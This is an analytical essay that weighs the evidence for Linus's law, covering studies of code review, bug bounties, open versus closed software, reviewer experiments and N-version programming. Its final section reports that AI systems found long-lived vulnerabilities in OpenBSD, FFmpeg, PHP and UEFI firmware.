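Paul and colleagues also found that reviewers caught some kinds of flaw far more often than others. Reviewers had caught all 53 uses of functions known to be dangerous, such as one that copies text without checking whether it fits, but only 9 of 81 failures to check input. The real gap may be smaller, because the researchers identified reviews that had caught something by searching comments for 105 words, including "overflow" and the names of several dangerous functions. That search would have missed a comment like "what if this is negative?" But the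 pattern makes sense, because a reviewer can recognise a dangerous function on sight but has to imagine the wrong input to notice a missing check.

### Popular projects

Most of the evidence people cite for Linus's law comes from *The Corrective Commit Probability Code Quality Metric* (Amit and Feitelson, 2020). Amit and Feitelson examined all 7,557 large, active projects on GitHub and estimated the share of each project's commits that were bug fixes from the wording of its commit messages. They compared popular projects (the top 5% by stars, which users award to projects they like) with less popular ones from the same organisation. In Google's popular projects, the share of bug fixes was 27% higher than in its other projects. If 20 in every 100 commits to the other projects were fixes, the popular ones would have had about 25.

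Google is unlikely to write worse code for its most popular projects, so more fixes in those projects should mean that people are finding more of the bugs, as the many-eyes claim predicts.

This depends on the two groups of projects starting with equally good code, and comparing projects from one organisation only partly ensures that. Popular projects may be more complicated, or their users may ask for more features. Elsewhere in the paper, a high share of fixes counts as a sign of poor quality, and by that standard projects with fewer developers have better code. But those projects could equally be finding fewer of their bugs, since the share of fixes depends on both how many bugs a project has and how many it finds.

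It also covers bugs of every kind. In *Do Bugs Foreshadow Vulnerabilities?*, Camilo, Meneely and Nagappan (2016) found no strong correlation between ordinary bugs and vulnerabilities in Chromium files, even for the files with the most severe vulnerabilities. Many users could be very good at reporting crashes in a popular project and still miss its vulnerabilities.

### Paying strangers to look

Bug bounties come closer to testing the claim for security, because participants are deliberately looking for vulnerabilities. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public bounty programmes on HackerOne, a website that connects companies with security researchers. The number of bugs found in a programme rose slightly faster than the number of researchers. Doubling the number of researchers was associated with about 2.14 times as many bugs.

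Extra effort by the same person brought much less. According to Maillart and colleagues' fitted curve, of every hundred researchers who found a first bug in a programme, only one or two found a tenth. When they counted each researcher's bugs across all programmes, about nine in a hundred reached ten. They concluded that each person has a particular set of skills and habits, exhausts the bugs it can find in one piece of software, and then does better elsewhere. They took this as support for Brady and colleagues' theory, and advised companies to keep recruiting new people rather than work harder to retain those who have already done well.

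In terms of the earlier formula, a newcomer is less likely to share the gap that has hidden the remaining flaws. Vulnerability reports for open-source projects also come from a large, scattered group. Researchers traced the reports of 4,756 vulnerabilities in Mozilla's programs, Apache's web server, PHP and Linux to 2,193 people and organisations, an average of about two vulnerabilities each.

The bounty figures, however, exaggerate how many bugs a new participant adds. They come from records of rewards, so they appear to leave out everyone who searched and found nothing. If researchers are counted only after finding a bug, the number of bugs is bound to rise with the number of researchers. A programme with many easy bugs would also attract more people.

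The data also can't show that researchers stop because they have run out of ideas, since they may prefer easier money elsewhere. Each new programme that opened in a given month was associated with roughly one fewer report to each existing programme, and Maillart and colleagues had no record of the hours researchers spent. Discoveries slowed only gradually after a programme opened. They estimated that the rate ten months after launch would be about 40% of the rate after one month, which suggests that plenty of bugs remained.

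Paying for bug reports also has side effects. Jeff Atwood, a programmer who co-founded the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, agreed after Heartbleed that somebody has to pay people to review code. In Coding Horror's *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow*, he pointed out that very few programmers have the security background to audit somebody else's code. But he worried that bounties encourage people to keep a flaw secret until they can collect the largest payment, and that projects without money will stop getting reports. His own open-source project had already received worthless reports from people hoping for a reward.

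### Open and closed software

If public source code attracts more reviewers, open programs might be expected to have fewer vulnerabilities than closed ones. In *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*, Schryen (2011) compared the vulnerabilities published up to January 2009 for eight open and nine closed packages that did similar jobs. The table shows four of the pairs. "Unpatched" means Schryen found no fix by the end of February 2009.

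| Open package | Published | Unpatched | Closed rival | Published | Unpatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 2 | 167 | 20% | Internet Explorer 7 | 74 | 66% |
| Thunderbird 1 (email) | 110 | 5% | Outlook Express 6 | 23 | 65% |
| Apache 2 | 80 | 26% | Microsoft IIS 5 | 83 | 48% |
| OpenOffice 2 | 19 | 21% | Microsoft Office 2003 | 99 | 4% |

Firefox had more than twice as many published vulnerabilities as Internet Explorer over almost exactly the same period. This could mean that Firefox was less secure, that more people were looking for flaws in it, or that Microsoft fixed flaws without publishing them. For similar reasons, Schryen did not treat the totals as a fair comparison of security.

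He concentrated instead on how severe the vulnerabilities were, how their number grew, and whether the makers fixed them. The typical severity score was 5.7 out of 10 for open packages and 6.8 for closed ones. Highly severe flaws typically made up about 30% of the total in an open package and 46% in a closed one. Neither difference was statistically significant. In 12 of the 17 packages, published vulnerabilities kept accumulating at a steady rate, and this was as true of open packages as of closed ones. Patching depended mostly on the maker's policy, and even Microsoft left very different proportions unfixed in different products. No open package was patched as poorly as the worst closed ones.

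Schryen concluded that open and closed software "do not significantly differ", but the study was too small to show that they are equally secure. It compared eight packages with nine, so only a very large difference would have been significant, and the difference in highly severe flaws came close to significance (p = 0.06). The study is evidence against the claim that opening the source makes a dramatic difference, but it can't rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

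### Who was looking at OpenSSL

All these comparisons count people who could have looked at the code, or who did some related job, rather than people who searched for vulnerabilities. For OpenSSL, the first number was much larger than the second. Millions of websites and devices relied on it, but before Heartbleed the project received about $2,000 a year in donations. Stephen Henson, its only full-time developer, earned around $20,000 a year and approved well over half of the changes to a library of more than 450,000 lines.

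The developers also earned some money through a foundation that Steve Marquess, a consultant, had set up so they could sell their services to companies that used OpenSSL. It brought in less than $1 million a year, and the customers mostly wanted new features, so the work tended to add code rather than check existing code. This is the free riding that Varian's model predicts, and it affected other projects too. OpenBSD, despite its reputation for security, nearly closed in early 2014 because it could not pay for electricity, and PHP has also been short of staff.

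The number of contributors to a project is a poor guide to how much security work it gets. In 2020, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports Linux and other open projects, and researchers at Harvard surveyed nearly 1,200 contributors to free and open-source software. On average, they spent 2.27% of their contributing time on security issues, and they had little desire to spend more. If that figure held for a project with a hundred contributors who each worked ten hours a week, security would get about 23 hours a week, a little over half of one full-time job. The respondents were self-selected, however, and a few specialists do much more than the average.

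Linux has more contributors, and better-paid ones, than almost any other open-source project. *Who Writes the Bugs?*, an analysis of Linux's history by the investment firm Pebblebed, reports that the person who introduced a bug also fixed it in 29.7% of cases. Other people fixed about 70%, which counts in favor of having many contributors. But the analysis covers who fixed bugs, not who found them, and Torvalds considered finding them the bigger challenge.

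### "The eyeballs weren't really looking"

At a conference in February 2015, Jim Zemlin, the Linux Foundation's executive director, asked why people were finding such damaging flaws in open-source code if Linus's law is true. Kerner (2015), in *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security*, quotes his answer: "In these cases the eyeballs weren't really looking." Raymond had similarly said of Heartbleed that "there weren't any eyeballs".

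Raymond's version is wrong as stated, because Henson reviewed the heartbeat code before adding it. Zemlin's more careful version fits much of what is known about OpenSSL and Bash. It fits Log4j less well, because users and maintainers noticed the behaviour but didn't recognise the danger.

The reply also implies that people would find the flaws if they did look, and OpenSSL's history since Heartbleed comes close to testing this. Zemlin began phoning companies for support soon after Heartbleed. On 24 April 2014, the Linux Foundation announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative, to which 13 companies each pledged $100,000 a year for three years. OpenSSL received about $550,000, and the initiative agreed to pay for two full-time developers. The initiative spent a further $95,000 on an audit of OpenSSL and $60,000 on a project that fuzzed open-source software.

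The first results supported Zemlin's view. Walden counted 91 vulnerabilities found in OpenSSL after Heartbleed, once the project had more people and money, so more review did quickly find more flaws.

Review of OpenSSL after Heartbleed did not find every vulnerability or keep serious new ones out. In February 2025, OpenSSL fixed a flaw it rated high in severity, which could let an impostor pose as a server when programs used an uncommon way of checking the server's identity. The flaw had been introduced in version 3.2 in late 2023, more than nine years after Heartbleed. The project fixed three more vulnerabilities in September 2025 and another twelve in January 2026.

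Researchers at Aisle, a company that uses AI to search code, found all twelve of the January flaws. Three were introduced between 1998 and 2000, so they had survived Laurie's audit, the rush of attention after Heartbleed, and more than a decade of paid work and fuzzing. The worst of the twelve, again rated high, could let an attacker crash a program, and possibly run code on the machine, by sending a malformed encrypted message. It affected only version 3.0 and later, so it was first released in 2021, when OpenSSL was among the most closely watched libraries in the world.

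Defenders of the funding can fairly point out that OpenSSL rated ten of the twelve vulnerabilities low severity. Perhaps the developers had already fixed most of the dangerous old flaws, and the remaining ones were obscure. That would be a real success for review, though not the one the many-eyes slogan describes.

No evidence could refute Zemlin's reply if "looking" means looking well enough to find the flaw. Someone could then say of the 1998 flaws that the auditors and the fuzzers weren't really looking either, and say the same after the next discovery. That reading makes the many-eyes claim true by definition and useless to anyone deciding whether to trust a program. Raymond's "enough" has the same problem, because one can always say that a crowd that missed a flaw was too small.

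The claim becomes testable again if its defenders say beforehand what counts as looking. Dirk Hohndel of the software company VMware came close to doing so. ESecurityPlanet's *With So Many Eyeballs, Is Open Source Security Better?* reports his view that the law works only where multiple people really do look at the code, and that the Linux kernel is a good example of proper code review. By that standard, vulnerabilities in Linux should be found quickly, but those that Alexopoulos and colleagues studied had lasted nearly five years on average.

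Zemlin's reply also removes part of the law's appeal. In Raymond's bazaar model, open code was supposed to attract reviewers without anyone having to hire them. If flaws are found only when somebody pays qualified people to search, a company with closed code can pay them too. Open code still has one advantage, because anyone, including Aisle and Mehta, can start searching it without asking permission.

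## Experiments on how well reviewers find planted flaws

To measure how often reviewers miss flaws, experimenters give many people the same piece of code, containing flaws the experimenters already know about, usually because they planted them. Project records can't show this rate because nobody knows how many flaws the code contained. Experimenters also decide who reviews what, so important code can't attract both extra reviewers and extra attackers, as the cinema's payments file did.

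In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to manually review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three types. One type was SQL injection, in which an attacker types part of a database command into a form and the program runs it. None of the developers found all seven, and the more experienced ones were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some may have found more partly because they were more willing to report suspicions.

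This is only weak evidence against the many-eyes claim, which requires just one person to find each flaw and allows different people to find different flaws. If each developer had an even chance of finding each flaw, a given developer would have a 1 in 128 chance of finding all seven, and most groups of 30 would contain nobody who did. Yet the chance that all 30 would miss a particular flaw would be about one in a billion. Cost is a more practical objection. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) cites the 2013 experiment for the view that manual review can be expensive and impractical, since it takes several reviewers to find a vulnerability.

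### A familiar flaw and an unfamiliar one

Reviewers are much more likely to find a flaw if they have seen one like it. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people to review a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. The researchers did not mention security. At least three years of professional programming experience was reported for 105 of the reviewers.

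Each person received one of two versions of the code. The first allowed SQL injection, which is covered in textbooks and a well-known web comic. The second, like the cinema code, was missing a line. It did not check the range of a number, so a user could benefit by entering a negative one.

Of the 80 reviewers given code with the SQL injection, 52 (65%) found it. Only 14 of the 66 given code with the negative-number flaw (21%) found that one. Both flaws come from a failure to check input, and similar fixes work for both. Reviewers who found the SQL injection most often said they did so because it was common and easy to notice, while those who found the other flaw mentioned review habits such as checking inputs.

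Both versions also contained an ordinary bug that gave a wrong result in an unusual case. Among the 66 people with the negative-number flaw, 37 found the bug, more than twice as many as found the vulnerability. In the other group, more people found the SQL injection than the bug. Vulnerabilities are therefore not always harder to spot than ordinary bugs. The negative-number flaw was harder because few people could picture the attack.

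The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again. Thirteen of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection now found it, and many of them said they had needed a reminder to think about security. The warning helped much less with the negative-number flaw, which was less familiar. Only 7 of the 52 who had missed it now found it, so 45 of the 66 reviewers (68%) never did. Some of those 45 had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

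In the experiment, participants who frequently reviewed code did better at finding the planted flaws, but years of professional experience made no significant difference. In Chromium OS, reviewers who had done more reviews missed more flaws. They may have been given the hardest changes, whereas the experiment assigned changes at random.

### Asking people to look for security problems

In *Less is More*, Braz and colleagues tested a remedy that takes much less effort than adding reviewers. They gave 150 people a 160-line code change that let users register for a website and contained two planted flaws. If a database error occurred, the program logged the user's email address and unencrypted password. The program also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly.

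One group received no special instructions. The researchers told a second group that they were interested in security issues and gave it a definition of a vulnerability. Two more groups received the same instructions and a checklist.

The table gives the results for the first two groups and for the first review in the 2021 experiment. The last column, calculated with the formula for independent reviewers, shows how many people like those in the experiment would have to review the code separately for a 99% chance that at least one finds the flaw.

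| Flaw | Asked to look for security problems? | Found it | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | No | 52 of 80 (65%) | 5 |
| Negative number | No | 14 of 66 (21%) | 20 |
| Password in log | No | 1 of 33 (3%) | 150 |
| Password in log | Yes | 19 of 41 (46%) | 8 |
| MD5 | No | 7 of 33 (21%) | 20 |
| MD5 | Yes | 25 of 41 (61%) | 5 |

Asking people to think about security reduced the number of reviewers needed to find the password in the log by about 140. That estimate is shaky because only one of the 33 reviewers without those instructions found the flaw. But even if the true rate without instructions were 10%, the project would need 44 reviewers instead of the 8 needed with instructions. The one uninstructed reviewer who found the flaw worked for a bank that emails its staff warnings about sensitive information in logs, which supports Raymond's point that a varied crowd is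 more likely to include somebody with the right experience.

Braz and colleagues report that people with the instructions were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability. That figure is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the number of people who found a flaw divided by the number who missed it. The share of people who found the MD5 flaw roughly tripled, and the share who found the password in the log rose about fifteenfold.

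The checklists made no significant difference beyond the instructions, even when the researchers cut the list from 22 questions to the seven that suited this code. Many people who missed the MD5 flaw despite having a checklist said they lacked the knowledge. A question about whether the program uses a strong method doesn't help a reviewer who believes MD5 is strong.

People who missed one flaw also tended to miss the other. According to the published totals, 33 of the 117 people who received security instructions found neither, compared with about 24 expected if finding one flaw were unrelated to finding the other. A project would therefore gain more from recruiting somebody who is good at finding flaws than from adding people at random.

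Reviewers who had no instructions and missed the password in the log most often said that they had been concentrating on other things or had overlooked the code. A few who missed the MD5 flaw thought that finding it was somebody else's job. One wrote, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." This resembles the free riding in Varian's model, but here nobody else was there to do the work.

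Reviewers in real projects probably resemble the group without instructions. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed about 180 developers, 105 of whom worked on security-sensitive software. Only nine mentioned security when asked what they focused on during code review, but 111 said they always considered it when asked about it directly. If these answers are typical, Zemlin's remark that "the eyeballs weren't really looking" is too simple, because people may read every line of a change without looking for vulnerabilities.

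The instructions may work less well in daily use. In an experiment, a request to look for security problems suggests that there is one. A reviewer who sees the same request on every change, most of which contain no vulnerability, could soon stop noticing it. The experiment also measured only whether people found the two flaws, not how many false alarms the request produced, which a project would want to know.

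### Adding people to a team

The estimates of how many reviewers are needed assume that people work separately and that somebody acts on everything they find. Companies have often used teams instead. Porter, Siy and colleagues tested the effect of team size at Lucent Technologies, where developers were writing a compiler for the company's telephone switches (*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, 1997). The defects were the developers' own accidental mistakes.

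Over 18 months, the researchers randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers to each of 88 pieces of new code, which averaged about 300 lines. The reviewers, mostly from a pool of 11 developers, each read the code alone and then met to agree on a list of defects. Some pieces went to two separate teams.

Pairs found more defects than single reviewers, but teams of four found no more than pairs. Splitting four reviewers into two pairs didn't help either. More reviewers still meant more hours of work, so Porter and colleagues suggested that cutting the usual team from four to two could save much effort without reducing the number of defects found.

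It is unclear why the extra two people added so little. Reviewers rarely found the same defects, so four should have found more than two. Porter and colleagues suspected that the meetings were the cause. Larger teams crossed more items off their lists, possibly including some real defects, and were no better at finding new defects during the discussion. Reviewers also spent much of their effort on other matters. Only 13% of the issues they wrote down before the meetings were true defects, and many of the rest were about style.

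But the experiment could also have missed a real benefit. At the typical rate of 12 defects per thousand lines, a 300-line piece of code yields only three or four, and only 13 pieces went to a single team of four. A follow-up, *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997), reported that the results varied a great deal for reasons other than team size and the number of sessions.

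Since nobody had planted these defects, Porter and colleagues didn't know how many the teams had missed. They tried to estimate the number with capture-recapture, a method that uses the overlap between reviewers. If two people each find ten defects and five are the same, each seems to find about half of what is there. Together they have found 15, and the total should be about 20. The researchers gave up on this method because reviewers often had found no defects in common.

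Even with more overlap, capture-recapture can't detect a blind spot that all the reviewers share. If the code contained ten more defects that neither person could see, their two lists would not change, and the estimate would still be 20. The Lucent reviewers may well have had such blind spots. They had similar backgrounds and at least five years in the same organisation, and few were highly experienced in C++, the language of the new code.

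The results are better evidence about review meetings than about the crowd Raymond described. Members of that crowd hardly need to talk to one another, and a volunteer who finds a flaw in an open program can report it without first persuading three colleagues.

### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

The best-known experiment on shared mistakes tested programmers rather than reviewers. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Its cost mostly limited it to safety-critical systems, but The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions again now that language models have made programs cheap to write.

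Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities, who were told not to discuss the work with one another, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar signals whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested 28th program.

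The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the average program failed about once in 1,400 inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures were independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

Voting still improved reliability substantially, but by far less than the formula predicted. Groups of three programs, taking the majority answer, failed about once in 25,000 inputs on average, about 17 times less often than a single program. If the failures had been independent, the groups would have failed only about once in 900,000 inputs.

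Some of the shared mistakes were simple. For example, the program had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which it could do by testing whether the angle at one of them was 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. They suggested that people may make many of the same mistakes, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes first and leaves the common ones. If the second explanation also holds for review, the flaws left in old code will tend to be those that most people overlook.

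Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They called its programming process casual and objected to its use of students, its small scale and its use of only 200 acceptance tests. They argued that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study of six programs, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs.

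In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in any of the Los Angeles experiments that reported failure rates. They also objected to counting identical faults, because two programs can fail on the same input through different faults if that input requires both to do something difficult. The critics had not published the figures needed to test for independence.

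Knight and Leveson's strongest evidence came from a NASA experiment in which teams at four universities wrote 20 programs using a process close to the one the critics recommended. Those programs didn't fail independently either, and one of the critics, John Kelly, had helped to run the experiment. This largely settles the argument about independence, but it doesn't show how much a stricter process would reduce shared failures. They noted that nobody had run a controlled experiment on that.

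The evidence about reviewers is indirect. Someone who would forget the 180-degree case when writing the program might not notice its absence when reading another person's version. But a reader has the code in front of them, and a line about zero degrees could remind them of 180. The experiment does show that working separately, even at different universities, does not make people's mistakes independent. The number of people who have separately checked a program is therefore a poor guide to the chance that they have all missed something.

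### Flaws too hard to plant

None of these experiments closely resembles the search for a flaw like Heartbleed. Their participants had less reason to try hard than a project's own developers do. In *Less is More*, the reward was a five-dollar donation to charity, and 357 of the 522 people who opened the experiment left before the end. Braz and colleagues acknowledged in their 2021 paper that people may pay more attention to software they work on. Developers also know their own software better than a stranger who sees it once.

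In other ways, the participants had an easier job. They had only about 150 lines to read, and everything they needed was on one page. To find Baron Samedit, a reviewer had to compare two separate parts of sudo, and to find Log4Shell in its manual, a reader had to know about an attack on different software. Two security engineers who tried the *Less is More* code before the experiment both found the two planted flaws, so they were easy for a specialist to find.

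Experimenters have to choose flaws that some participants will find, because they can't measure whether instructions or experience help if everybody misses the flaw. Both experiments by Braz and colleagues began with pilot runs to check, among other things, how many people found the flaws. Choosing flaws this way excludes the kind that survives for decades. If one reviewer in a thousand can see a flaw, a group of 150 has an 86% chance of missing it, and experimenters then can't distinguish it from a flaw that nobody can see.

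## What AI systems found in code that people had already reviewed

A different kind of reviewer may find a flaw that a whole group of reviewers has missed. In 2026, AI systems searched many of the programs that people had been reading, testing and fuzzing for decades, and found vulnerabilities that those people had missed.

In these searches, nobody gave human auditors the same files, instructions and budget as the AI systems, so a discovery may be due to a new kind of reviewer or simply to more reviewing.

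In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and published a detailed account of how researchers used it to look for vulnerabilities, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the program's files by how likely they were to contain one. Each run then concentrated on a different file, so that hundreds of runs would not all find the same flaw. In a typical run, the model read the code, guessed what might go wrong, and ran the program to check. A final run judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

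Some of these methods would help human reviewers too. Every run included an explicit instruction to look for security problems, and such an instruction made a large difference in Braz and colleagues' second experiment. The runs also started with the riskiest files, whereas volunteers tend to read what interests them.

### Errors that looked harmless

The oldest flaw that Mythos Preview had found by April was in OpenBSD, the operating system that Ozment and Schechter studied. When one computer sends data to another, the receiver acknowledges the pieces that arrive, so the sender can resend the missing ones. In 1998 OpenBSD's developers added a standard improvement that lets the receiver acknowledge separate ranges, such as pieces 4 to 10 when piece 3 is missing. The sender keeps a list of the gaps.

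The new code contained two errors. The first was that it checked the end of an acknowledged range but not the start. This did no harm by itself, since acknowledging pieces −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging 1 to 10. The second error occurred when a message closed the only gap on the list and opened a new one at the same time. OpenBSD would then try to attach the new gap to a record it had just deleted. That seemed impossible, because the start of the range would have to be below one number and also above a larger one.

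Together, the errors let an attacker crash the machine. Because OpenBSD never checked the start of the range, an attacker could send a value so far out of bounds that the arithmetic wrapped around, like a mileage counter passing its highest reading. This made both conditions true.

A reviewer who noticed only one of these errors could have justified leaving it alone. Two reviewers who had each noticed one error could have found the vulnerability only by talking to each other, which Raymond thought debuggers hardly need to do. The flaw was in OpenBSD for nearly all of Ozment and Schechter's study period, but it is not among their 140 vulnerabilities because nobody had found it.

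The model also found a flaw in FFmpeg, a set of video and audio tools. To decode a common video format, FFmpeg divides each frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each small block belongs to. In 2003 a programmer chose a value to mean "no slice yet" that could also be a very high slice number. Real videos have only a handful of slices per frame, so this caused no problems. The mistake became a vulnerability in 2010, when somebody reorganised the code. A frame with tens of thousands of slices could then make FFmpeg write outside its memory.

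FFmpeg is one of the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without exposing the bug. The line fails only when it receives a particular number, which random changes to a video will almost never produce. In the formula for independent reviewers, p, the chance that one attempt finds the bug, was close to zero, so even five million attempts were unlikely to find it. Mythos Preview could read the code and work out which number would trigger the bug. A person could have done the same, so the five million runs are better evidence of a gap in fuzzing than of a gap in human ability.

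Neither flaw was a disaster. The FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into a working attack. The OpenBSD flaw could only crash machines, and it was the most serious one found there in about a thousand runs, which reflects well on OpenBSD's developers.

Carlini and colleagues wrote that many of the vulnerabilities the model found were ten or twenty years old. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* describes another old one, which Carlini found with an Anthropic programming tool. It was one of several Linux flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network. Carlini said of such flaws, "I have never found one of these in my life before."

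A count of the flaws by age would be more useful than "many". Under the exponential curve that fits known lifetimes, about 9% of flaws last at least ten years and 0.8% last at least twenty. If much more than 0.8% of the flaws that AI systems find are at least twenty years old, then the earlier data was missing the flaws that are hardest to find.

### What a search costs

The thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000. By comparison, the Core Infrastructure Initiative's audit of OpenSSL after Heartbleed cost $95,000, although the two kinds of work are not equivalent.

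The run that found the 1998 flaw cost under $50. Carlini and colleagues warned that this number makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could know beforehand which run would succeed. An average run cost at most $20, so $50 would have bought two or three. If only one of the thousand runs found the flaw, three picked at random would have had a 0.3% chance of including it.

Otto (2026), in *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention*, reported that Quang Luong of the security firm Calif used OpenAI's programming tool Codex to find a critical flaw in Java, one of the most widely used programming languages. The search reportedly took about an hour and cost under $200. Luong came across the flaw while working on an attack against a phone maker's devices, according to Greig (2026) in *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug*. Here too, the $200 doesn't include searches, by Luong or anyone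 else, that found nothing.

These prices also leave out much of the human work. Anthropic hired security professionals to check reports before sending them to a program's maintainers. They gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports, and were within one level of it in 98%.

False alarms are less of a problem for memory-safety flaws, because a standard tool can confirm that a program has accessed memory it shouldn't have. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on these flaws partly for this reason. When Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs found by an earlier model, all of them were real. No such tool would confirm the cinema's flaw, because the program is also meant to pay out money when a customer is due a refund.

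Cheaper searches weaken the free-rider problem. If the price fell tenfold, any of the fifty companies in the example would be in the same position as the one whose engineer liked hunting for bugs, and would buy far more hours of searching even if the others contributed nothing. But attackers pay the lower price too. Anderson's Paddy, who had to fit his testing around a day job, can now leave the search running while he is at work.

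### The PHP flaw that somebody had seen

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026 its developers released fixes for two critical vulnerabilities, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run commands on a server without a password. Governments urged companies to install the fixes, and Wikipedia took some services offline until its staff had installed them. Sabin (2026) wrote in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* that the discovery proved AI can uncover "critical flaws humans missed for decades".

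That is wrong for one of the two flaws. The PHP Foundation, a non-profit that pays people to work on the language, set out the history in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). PHP limits the memory that each request may use. If a request reached the limit while PHP was preparing certain data, PHP could leave the unfinished data behind and later treat it as complete.

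In 2024 the security company Quarkslab carried out PHP's first outside audit in years. While fixing a problem Quarkslab had reported, a developer working for the Foundation noticed the first signs of the memory-limit flaw. People suspected that an attacker might be able to use it, but nobody found a way, and problems with obvious consequences took priority.

The security team developed several fixes, but each had a serious drawback. One might break existing programs, another might give attackers a new way to crash servers, and another would have required changes to many add-ons by people the team had little hope of coordinating. The team made decisions by consensus and feared choosing wrongly, so work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation called this "a structural failure".

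On 30 July 2026, Calif began another audit of PHP. On 11 August, one of its researchers reported a way to run commands on a server through the same underlying fault, and OpenAI independently reported that fault the same day. The security company Wiz and OpenAI then made further reports. Fixing the flaw became the Foundation's top priority, and staff eventually worked through weekends and around the clock. The release came 71 days after the first reports.

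So a person had seen the fault two years earlier. In 2024 people lacked a demonstration of how dangerous it was, and the researchers who used AI supplied one. Similarly, Ryan Mallon described the PwnKit bug eight years before Qualys worked out how to exploit it. PHP's developers had several possible fixes and couldn't agree on one, whereas Raymond had predicted that the fix would be "obvious to someone".

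News reports have simplified the story in other ways. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that officials took no action in 2024, but the Foundation describes repeated attempts at a fix. The Foundation has an interest in defending itself, but it also admits to the delay, which makes its version more believable. The headline *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) is accurate, but it doesn't distinguish knowing about the bug from knowing that strangers can take over a server with it.

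The 2024 signs concerned only the memory-limit flaw. The other flaw arose when a fatal error left PHP pointing to memory that belonged to an earlier request. People may have missed this one until 2026. Sabin reported that both flaws had existed for decades, but didn't date the change that introduced either. Without those dates, neither flaw's lifetime can be compared with those that researchers have measured from PHP's records, which average nearly eight years.

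The general danger was old. According to Calif's *php2shell* (2026), Stefan Esser found in 2004 the first remotely exploitable flaw connected with PHP's memory limit, and considered it serious enough to keep his attack code private. As with Log4Shell, people could then have looked for the same kind of problem elsewhere in PHP.

After PHP2Shell, Bergmann turned what its two flaws had in common into an automatic check, which he described in *The wrong crash* (2026). The check looks for anything PHP keeps after finishing a request that still refers to memory the request used. Two weeks after the October release, a test he was running to confirm a known bug crashed in an unexpected place, and the check identified the cause as another critical vulnerability, this time in the code that handles time zones. PHP's developers released a fix on 19 November.

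A project can also decide in advance not to treat a type of flaw as a security issue. Calif's *MAD Bugs* describes a different PHP flaw, 21 years old, in a function that rebuilds stored data. In August 2017, after years of such discoveries, PHP's developers stopped classing memory errors in that function as security issues, arguing that nobody should give it untrusted data. Some programmers did anyway. After that decision, a low count of published vulnerabilities in the function would have been weak evidence that it was safe.

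### Firmware without a maintainer

Firmware is the software that runs first when a computer is switched on. Most hardware makers build theirs from EDK II, an open-source project that includes code for starting a computer over a network. That code copied incoming error messages into a fixed-size block of memory and mishandled any that were too long. An attacker on the network could use this flaw to run code before the operating system loaded. The project's maintainers rated its severity 9.5 out of 10.

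The faulty calculation dates from April 2008, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026). Earlier coverage called the flaw 16 years old, counting from November 2010, when developers carried the mistake into the code for a newer version of the internet's addressing system.

Google's firmware security team found the flaw in May 2026 with a system built on the company's Gemini models. Anthropic found it in early September with an unreleased model that had only the source code, with no crash reports or testing tools to guide its search.

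*Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026) relays Anthropic's statement that maintainers had revised the code four times, auditors had reviewed it, and fuzzing projects had tested it. The flaw was a copying error of a kind that textbooks warn about. However, the package containing the code had had no designated maintainer since mid-2023, and in February 2026 the project named it as its most urgent unmaintained package.

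Quarkslab's researchers had already reported nine vulnerabilities in the same package in a notice on Openwall (2024), a security site, after what they called "a cursory inspection". Most were in the code for the newer addressing system, which also contained a copy of the 2008 mistake. Finding nine flaws in a quick look suggests that few people had looked hard before, which fits Zemlin's remark about OpenSSL. The report should also have prompted a thorough search, but the 2008 mistake remained for another two and a half years.

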